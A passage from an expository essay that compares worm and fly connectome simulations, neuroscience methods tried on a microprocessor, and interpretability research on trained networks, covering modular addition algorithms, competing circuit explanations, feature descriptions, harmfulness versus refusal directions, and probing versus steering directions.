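This is partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue and reach cells with no synapse from the releasing neuron. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the wiring would suggest that it has no effect on the AWB neurons, which detect repellents, but activating RID excited them. The response was reduced or absent in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way. The screen also found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, without synapses.

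The comparison has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawl at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, and the experimenters held them still during the recordings. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. But the silent but directly connected pairs and the effects of RID don't depend on the simulation, so the conclusion that the map is missing something important seems sound.

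Even with all the missing signals added, a researcher would need other information to identify a neuron's function. For example, the measurements showed that the neuron AVJ excites AVD. Earlier work had suggested that AVJ promotes forward movement after the worm lays eggs, while AVD is active when something makes the worm back away. Randi and colleagues therefore proposed that AVJ also helps to coordinate backward movement. This inference is sensible, but it relies on years of watching worms as well as on the measured signal.

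### What modellers add to the worm's wiring

People who build working models of the worm have to fill these gaps. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, started with the connections among 279 neurons and added the following:

- rules for how each neuron's voltage changes and how its synapses release their chemicals
- a sign for each type of synapse
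- a map from motor neurons to muscles, and from muscle activity to force
- a flexible body in a fluid, with feedback from the body's position to the neurons

They counted more than 50,000 possible combinations of such choices. They deliberately did not tune their basic model to any behaviour. When they bent the simulated body with waves of force alone, its postures differed from those of real worms by about 20 percent, whatever the rhythm of the waves. When they also ran the effects of the waves through the simulated nervous system, the difference fell to about 4 or 5 percent, but only for waves that repeated roughly every two seconds. The wiring and the generic rules together seem to favour a particular crawling rhythm that nobody built into the model.

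A smaller model shows more clearly what the map supplies. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 neurons that take part in switching between forward and backward crawling. The activity $x_i$ of each one follows

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta \sum_j W_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\max(0, x_j)$$

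The first term describes how the neuron behaves by itself. The second covers direct electrical connections, whose relative strengths $W_{ij}$ come from the map. The third covers chemical synapses, for which the map shows only which of the $A_{ij}$ are zero. Morrison and Young estimated the rest, including their signs, from recordings of brain activity in living worms.

The model switches between the two states much as real worms do, but it also receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, so some of its realism comes from the recordings. The researchers chose the 15 neurons because earlier experiments had already linked most of them to crawling forward or backward, so the labels "forward neuron" and "reversal neuron" were built into the model rather than derived from it. In the journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural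 dynamics*, the researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's measurements. They found that the unstimulated network settles into a state that favours going forward.

Other models vary in how closely they follow the wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes a simulation without neuropeptide signals. Its groups of synchronised neurons differ from the communities that other researchers found in Randi's atlas. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* instead learns from recordings how each neuron's activity depends on the earlier activity of the neurons that feed into it. Researchers can then "activate" a neuron in the model and see what follows. Such a model can predict activity well without including all the steps by which one neuron affects another.

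### A fly's brain simulated from its wiring

Given the worm results, one might expect a simulation of the much larger fly brain to fail badly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled some 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, and the simulation did surprisingly well. Each simulated neuron follows the same simple rule:

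$$T\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_0), \qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and $g$ is the input it receives from other neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to a neighbour's $g$ for each synapse between them. An inhibitory neuron subtracts the same amount. $g$ then decays with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. A single impulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons fire only when many impulses arrive close together. The 0.275 millivolts is the only value that Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust.

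The researchers first tested feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. So the result depends on the fly's specific wiring, not just on the network's large size and rough statistics.

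For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and checked whether the proboscis extended:

| Simulation's prediction | Types tested | Proboscis extended |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 will fire | 11 | 10 |
| MN9 will not fire | 95 | 4 |

The simulation was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But so few types cause extension that predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87 percent. The 10 correct "yes" predictions out of 11 are much more impressive than the overall score. Shiu and colleagues recognise this problem, and report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment, or 84 percent without this screen.

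Some taste neurons, identified by a receptor called Ir94e, respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, they inhibited MN9. When the researchers activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. They still extended it to strong sugar, as the simulation had predicted, whereas activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response even to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues therefore now call the Ir94e neurons aversive. The label fits the proboscis response well, but it describes only that response, and the same cells could still draw a fly toward salt in some other way.

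The simulation also revealed a case in which looking at each connection separately is misleading. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group strongly excited that neuron in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although one would expect both groups to excite it from the synapse counts. The second group also seems to excite three inhibitory neurons that act on the same target. Silencing those three in the simulation lets the second group's signal through, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

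Most of the failures have understandable causes. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not simulated ones. Phantom is probably inhibitory and seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, neurons are silent unless something drives them, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, probably relies on neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out, as does the worm's wiring diagram.

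The fly simulation did better than the worm simulation, probably in part because the questions were easier. Randi and colleagues asked for the size of the response in every pair of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular neuron would fire at all, in circuits that biologists already knew to be fairly direct. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the exact firing rates in their simulation are unlikely to be right. Another reason is that they knew both ends of each circuit, since earlier experiments had shown which neurons detect sugar and which muscle MN9 moves. With those labels fixed, we can learn a good deal about the cells in between from the wiring. Without them, the simulation would still run, but we couldn't interpret a burst of activity in MN9. The same approach has worked beyond feeding and grooming. Shiu and colleagues describe how Sapkal and colleagues activated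 sugar-sensing neurons and neurons involved in walking at the same time in the simulation to find neurons that regulate walking.

### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In the fly and the worm, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in home computers and game consoles in the late 1970s and 1980s. They simulated each of its 3,510 transistors, then treated the chip like an animal whose three behaviours were starting the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

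They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. (These published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) A neuroscientist with comparable results from an animal might well conclude that the cells necessary for just one behavior were specialized for it.

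But no transistor on the chip has the specific function of running *Donkey Kong*. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. All the games use the same small set of operations in different orders. If only one of them needs a certain operation while starting up, every transistor required for that operation will look specific to that game, until someone tries a fourth game that also needs it. The lesions correctly showed that a game fails without those transistors. The mistake was to infer that a behaviour is a transistor's function because the transistor is necessary for it.

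Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses, much as some cells in the visual cortex are, although none of those shown has any direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably just differed between stages of the game. Averaging activity over whole regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

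Some analyses found real features of the chip. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where results build up. During *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns, picked up the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing. Understanding how the chip works requires both facts, but neither suggests the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

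The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains, unlike chips, are variable, and if one circuit in a brain fails, another can often take over. A chip runs any program on the same fixed hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes whenever the animal learns. The brain also evolved, whereas engineers designed the chip. He therefore sees no reason to expect methods that work on one to work on the other.

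I think some of these differences support Jonas and Kording's argument. Spare circuits make lesions harder to interpret, and variability doesn't make recordings easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should be the simpler case because it has one type of transistor and no randomness.

The point about software is stronger. A chip is built to run programs that its designers never saw, so no part of it could have been selected for a particular game. The crayfish's giant fibres serve one kind of escape, and evolution may well have kept them for that. When a lesion abolishes one behaviour, the inference that the damaged part is specialised for it is therefore initially more plausible in an animal than in the chip, but it still needs support from other tests. Jonas and Kording themselves say that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, and that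 they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up their challenge with a small part of the fly's brain that tracks the fly's heading. Its author argues that simulating such a circuit neuron by neuron reproduces what it does without explaining how. He therefore reduced the circuit to its effective layout, a ring, and searched for connection strengths that would let a single bump of activity, whose position represents the heading, stay in place on the ring. This worked partly because he had a good idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording similarly say that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched the chip for one.

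### Why trained networks make a better test

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing neuroscience tools on trained networks instead of chips. These networks resemble brains more closely than chips do, and researchers can still record every unit and change any connection. If an explanation fails, researchers cannot blame an unrecorded brain region or an unmeasured chemical, as neuroscientists often have to.

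Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works either. A researcher who knows the answer can steer a method toward it without noticing, and test cases that people can easily understand will favour methods that find easily understood answers. She would judge a method by whether the explanation it suggests correctly predicts the results of new experiments on the network.

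Work on learned networks has cast doubt on the common assumption that cells which respond selectively to something are especially important for dealing with it. Lindsay cites several studies in which the selectivity of single units had little to do with how well the network performed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Neuroscientists may have relied on selectivity partly because for decades they could record only one cell at a time.

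### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

The best understood trained networks perform very small tasks. A popular one is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Two different accounts of how networks do this appeared in 2023, both by researchers who could see every weight.

Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30 degrees from the next, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. In the account by Neel Nanda and colleagues, now called the "clock", the network adds the two angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Networks don't store angles directly, but sines and cosines, so adding angles requires multiplication:

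$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that avoid these products. In the "pizza" account, which they set out in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 9 and 5, this point is at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210 gives 420, which again leads to 2. Doubling also deals with an awkward feature of midpoints, which is that pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The table shows this for five sums that all equal 2:

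| Sum | Positions | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | None | 0 |

Doubling 30 degrees and doubling 210 degrees give the same direction, so opposite slices of the pizza stand for the same answer. The method gives no answer when the two numbers being added are directly opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks handle this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. They also usually learn to add with a prime number such as 59 in place of 12, so no two numbers are exactly opposite.

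This weakness is what makes the two accounts testable. A network gives each possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, a single circle contributes

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 9 + 5, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the pizza gives it 0.5. For 8 + 6, the clock again gives 1, but the pizza gives 0.87. If the scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are, the network is using something like the pizza method.

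Which method a network learns seems to depend on which operations are easy for it. The pizza needs only absolute values. These are simple for a standard network, in which each unit passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza in small language-model-style networks whose attention was constant. (Attention is the component that decides how much weight to give each input, and when it can vary, it provides a way to multiply.)

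Even the pizza account had a gap. Zhong and colleagues knew that one layer doubled the angle because they had tried every possible input, but they treated the layer itself as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the doubling as an approximate integral. If the midpoint lies in direction $\theta$, then

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \max\big(0, \cos(\theta - \varphi)\big)\cos 2\varphi \; d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos 2\theta$$

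The network takes an angle $\theta$ as input and outputs $2\theta$. Each unit in the layer has a preferred direction $\varphi$ and is active when the midpoint lies on its side of the circle. The next layer sums the units' activity with weights that follow $\cos 2\varphi$. Because the number of units is finite, this sum approximates the integral with a small error. No single unit doubles the angle, and a researcher who examined the units one at a time would find only that they were tuned to different directions.

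### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows that one can often identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 14 leave 2 when divided by 3, and several leave 4 when divided by 5, but only 14 does both.

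A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the network uses approximate remainders. In one of Zhong's pizza networks, the response of one group of units goes through 15 full waves as the input runs from 0 to 58. Since 59 divided by 15 is 3.93, a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group therefore favours a set of answers spaced about 4 apart. Groups with other wavelengths favour other sets, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. The researchers found the same pattern in a clock network. When they renumbered the inputs so that each unit's response became a single slow wave, the pizza units looked almost the same as ordinary ones.

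Whether there are two algorithms or one depends on what is being explained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* acknowledges that clocks and pizzas differ at a low level, and the 2023 findings about their scores still hold. The shared method better explains why so many different networks succeed at this task, but to tell on which sums a particular network's confidence is lowest, one needs to know whether it multiplies or takes midpoints. *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* raise the same issue, since they follow the same rule for finding food but implement it with opposite chemistry. It is a little surprising that the issue also arises in networks this small, where every weight is available and the task can be stated in one sentence.

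### When several explanations pass the same tests

The clock and the pizza at least make different predictions. It would be worse if several explanations of the same network passed every test, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, reports this result in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. One can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways, such as "either is on, but not both" or "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". They counted 56 such ways of limited complexity, all of which give the same outputs through different steps.

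It helps to look at a network simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that one unit adds the two inputs, and that another adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The output is the first unit minus twice the second:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit is above zero when either input is on, and the second when both are, so the network seems to compute "either, but not both". It can also be described as adding in binary, where the first unit counts the inputs that are on, the second carries a 1 when the count reaches 2, and the output is the last digit of the sum. Both descriptions fit perfectly. But the network can't be checking for "the first without the second" as an intermediate step, because neither unit distinguishes the first input from the second.

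Logic and arithmetic are compatible descriptions of this toy network, so one could accept both. Méloux and colleagues found a more troubling ambiguity when they tested two common strategies for explaining a network. Some researchers first find a part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own and then work out what its units do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that match its steps, checking the match by changing activations and watching the output. Neither strategy led to a unique answer. With the first, several different parts of one network could each reproduce the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. With the second, different algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places.

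Some of this freedom comes from how researchers translate activations into steps. The first unit in the table takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it means "either" if the line between "off" and "on" is drawn below 1, and "both" if it is drawn above 1. More algorithms will fit when researchers have more freedom to choose such translations.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation between them. Researchers usually require the translation to be linear, which roughly means that each step of the algorithm must correspond to a direction in the network's activations, but the standard definition of a match doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues also tried unrestricted translations on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences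 such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models can't do this, but they still got a perfect score on the test for containing an algorithm that can.

As long as different sentences produce different activations, the activations retain all the information needed to find the answer. A powerful enough translation can then compute the answer itself, making it look as if the network did. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that, if any mapping is allowed, even an ordinary object like a rock carries out every simple computation.

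Sutter's result means that the claim "this network implements that algorithm" is nearly uninformative unless it specifies how complicated the translation between them may be. The result doesn't make explanations of networks arbitrary, because nobody has to accept an unlimited translation. Allowing only linear translations is reasonable if networks store concepts along directions, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

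Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic than Méloux and colleagues. They hold that a network's learned structure provides one ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, and that researchers are trying to recover it. This could be true even if dozens of explanations pass today's tests, since the tests may be too weak. It is less convincing for the XOR network in the table. The logical and arithmetical descriptions of that network agree about every activation and every output, so no stricter test of the network could separate them. A stricter test did separate Zhong's modular addition networks from Nanda's. Both give the same answers, but they differ in how the score of the right answer changes with the distance between the two inputs.

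## Learned networks: what detects a concept and what controls the response

A feature in a language model, like a cell between a frog's eye and its muscles, has both causes and effects, and researchers can name it after either. Until recently they mostly named features after their causes. They collected the passages that activated a feature most strongly, then asked another language model what the passages had in common. Lettvin and colleagues had chosen the name "bug perceivers" in much the same way. Such a name may be a poor guide to what the rest of the system does with the signal.

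### Describing a feature by its inputs and by its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war", so a name based on only one of them would be misleading.

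The researchers tested descriptions of features in two ways. In the input-based test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce more activity on average. In the output-based test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model picks which of the three sets of text fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

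The descriptions came from three kinds of evidence. The first was the usual collection of passages that activate the feature. The second was the words that the feature promotes directly. If $v$ is the feature's direction and $u_t$ is the model's output weights for a word $t$, then $u_t \cdot v$ is roughly how much the feature raises that word's score. The third was the words whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature while the model read random text.

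Most of the features came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and nearly all the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any given input. The other features were single neurons. The study covered about 12,000 features in all, from four models with at most eight billion weights.

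Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted words did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions based on all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. The main exception was on the input test, where a more elaborate method that other researchers had tuned to predict activating text still did best.

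Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. In 41 cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23, they fitted together as in the "trade war" example, and in another 23, the output description was a broader version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so the sample can't show how often the usual method gives a description that fails the output test.

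Knowing what a feature does can help researchers find what activates it. In some sparse autoencoders, up to 29 percent of the features looked "dead" because no text in the researchers' collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the words that dead features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9 percent of those in another component. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single word, so they show that the features can become active, but not that they do anything in ordinary text.

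### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the same distinction into two scores. Both start from the 20 words that a feature promotes most. The input score is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the best-placed word from the list. If the word has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ words, the score is the increase in

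$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

One feature in the eighth layer of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model complete "She saw a" as a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

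These cases were fairly typical. Among 6,800 features from two sizes of the model, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. The few features with both often promoted a word that usually goes with the one they responded to. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

The input score measures something narrower than detection, so these results don't necessarily show a division into sensory and motor features. The score is high only if a feature responds to the same words that it promotes. A feature that responded to "she brushed her" and promoted "hair" would get an input score of zero, even though it would detect places where "hair" is likely to come next. The late features may therefore detect contexts that the score doesn't measure. A middle-layer feature that acts on the output only through later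 features would also get a low output score, however important it was. Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds in the middle layers and suggest that features there play intermediate roles.

Selecting features by output score improves steering, but it accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report. They compare their results with figures that an earlier group published for the same benchmark, which were 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers tested. Without any selection, their own runs already scored 0.29 and 0.39. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised those scores to 0.55 and 0.47, improvements of 86 and 21 percent. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

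### Harmfulness and refusal

The labels "recognition of harm" and "command to refuse" predict the same thing as long as a chat model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by looking at cases where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room.

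Zhao and colleagues studied three open chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, in versions with seven or eight billion weights. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for each. They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after fixed markers that close the user's turn. By either point, the model has processed the entire request.

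At each place, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more. At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests resembled other harmful requests even when the model later accepted them. At the end of the whole input, the mistakes grouped by what the model was about to do, so harmless requests that it would refuse resembled the refused harmful ones.

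This gave two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the first place, and the refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and accepted requests at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged around 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer, Llama 3 refused 94 percent of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

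So far, both directions could still be commands to refuse, one stronger than the other. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the user's request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm should now push the model toward "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should push it toward "No".

| What the researchers added | Reply to a harmless request | Reply to the question about harm |
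|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refuses more often | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

The middle row is the most informative. The same push produced refusals in one setting and agreement in the other, so it can't simply promote a certain kind of word. It behaves like information that the model can use in more than one way, and a descriptive label requires that second use. The bottom row alone would be weak evidence, because the answer was already "No" and a direction with no effect would have left it unchanged. But subtracting the refusal direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", so the direction did affect the wording of the reply. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and subtracting the refusal direction did not.

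Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the claim that models have an internal signal that follows harmfulness fairly well and affects at least two kinds of reply. This is weaker than their own claim that models have an internal "belief" about harmfulness. They also found that the harmfulness direction differs between types of risk, while the refusal direction stays much the same. This is what one would expect if many kinds of harm lead to one response, as many chemicals lead to one kind of turn in *E. coli*.

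### The geometry of probing and steering

Zhao's two directions were for two different concepts. Even for a single concept, the best direction for detecting it may differ from the best direction for changing the model's behaviour, mostly for statistical reasons.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $w$ the list of weights, the score is

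$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$$

and a score above some threshold counts as detecting the concept. Steering instead adds a multiple $a$ of a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + a\,w$$

Probing and steering each need only a direction, so researchers have often found a direction $w$ that works as a probe and then steered with it. They can't use the same probe to check whether steering changed the model's behaviour, because adding $aw$ to the activation raises the probe's score by $a(w \cdot w)$ either way.

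Suppose that a layer has just two neurons and that each is higher by 1, on average, in texts with the concept than in texts without it. The mean difference between the two classes of text is then $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$. Within each class, the neurons vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 9. A good probe should rely more on the first neuron, because the second is noisier. One can measure how well a probe separates the classes by squaring the gap between their average scores and dividing it by the variance of the scores within a class:

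$$J(w) = \frac{(w_1 + w_2)^2}{w_1^2 + 9w_2^2}$$

To find the best weights, write $u_1 = w_1$ and $u_2 = 3w_2$. Then

$$J = \frac{\left(u_1 + \tfrac13 u_2\right)^2}{u_1^2 + u_2^2}$$

which depends only on the direction of $u$ and is largest when $u$ points along $(1, \tfrac13)$. The best probe is therefore $w = (1, \tfrac19)$. Each weight is the neuron's mean difference divided by its variance.

The mean difference points at 45 degrees to the first axis and the best probe at about 6 degrees, so they are 39 degrees apart. If the activations follow bell curves, a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it 77 percent of the time with the best probe, and 67 percent of the time with the mean difference. For any number of neurons, the rule is

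$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances within the classes. Statisticians call this direction Fisher's discriminant.

When the noise in different neurons is correlated, the probe can even give weight to a neuron that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, neuron A might respond to both the concept and some disturbance, while neuron B responds only to the disturbance. Subtracting B from A gives a cleaner signal, so the best probe gives B a negative weight. Steering with that probe would needlessly push B down. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues made a similar point about brain recordings.

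This explains why the two directions can differ, but which is better for steering depends on what the later layers respond to, so researchers have to try both. If the later layers respond only to the second neuron in the example, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that neuron's activation by 0.71, while the same push along the probe changes it by only 0.11. If they respond only to the first neuron, the probe is better, with a change of 0.99 against 0.71.

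### Moving between the best probe and the mean difference

Several 2026 preprints report this kind of comparison. The steered models were small and open, with at most 12 billion weights where sizes are given below, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models most people use.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the best probe and the mean difference:

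$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, so $\lambda$ adds the same amount to every neuron's variance. A small $\lambda$ leaves the correction for noise almost intact. A very large one makes the differences between the variances negligible, so the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-neuron example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 5, gives a direction 22 degrees from the mean difference. Adding some $\lambda I$ is also necessary in practice, because a real layer has thousands of neurons and researchers have too few examples to estimate $\Sigma$ well enough to invert it.

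They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion weights. For truthfulness, the texts were questions followed by true or false answers, and steering succeeded if it made the true answer more likely relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the texts were restaurant and shop reviews, and the measure was how far steering favoured positive words over negative ones. Stronger steering changes a model more in every respect, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

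In all three models and for both concepts, probes worked best with $\lambda$ close to the average variance. At that setting, they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect on answers.

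The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. But the directions came from one kind of text and the steering was done on another. When the texts matched, the in-between direction lost its advantage in two models and kept a smaller one in the third, but the gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained.

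The researchers also repeated the comparison for both concepts at ten depths in each of the three models, making 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay at least as far toward the mean difference as the best probes. The result is consistent, but it is weaker evidence than 59 independent confirmations would be, because the combinations share three models and two sets of texts.

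Sadeghi and Becker found a related difference when they moved directions from one model to another with a linear map. Probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. The mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of its steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 transfers it kept a smaller share than the probe did. However, nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by criteria they had set beforehand, and some of the loss may come from the map.

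### Perfect detection with weak control

A model asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, may make one up. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 contains a signal that would let it avoid this. They gave it 50 questions about invented things and 50 matched questions about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated the two sets on questions left out of its training. A similar detector could also tell obscure real things from well-known ones, which supports the view that the signal partly reflects how familiar the model is with a name, and not just how odd invented names look.

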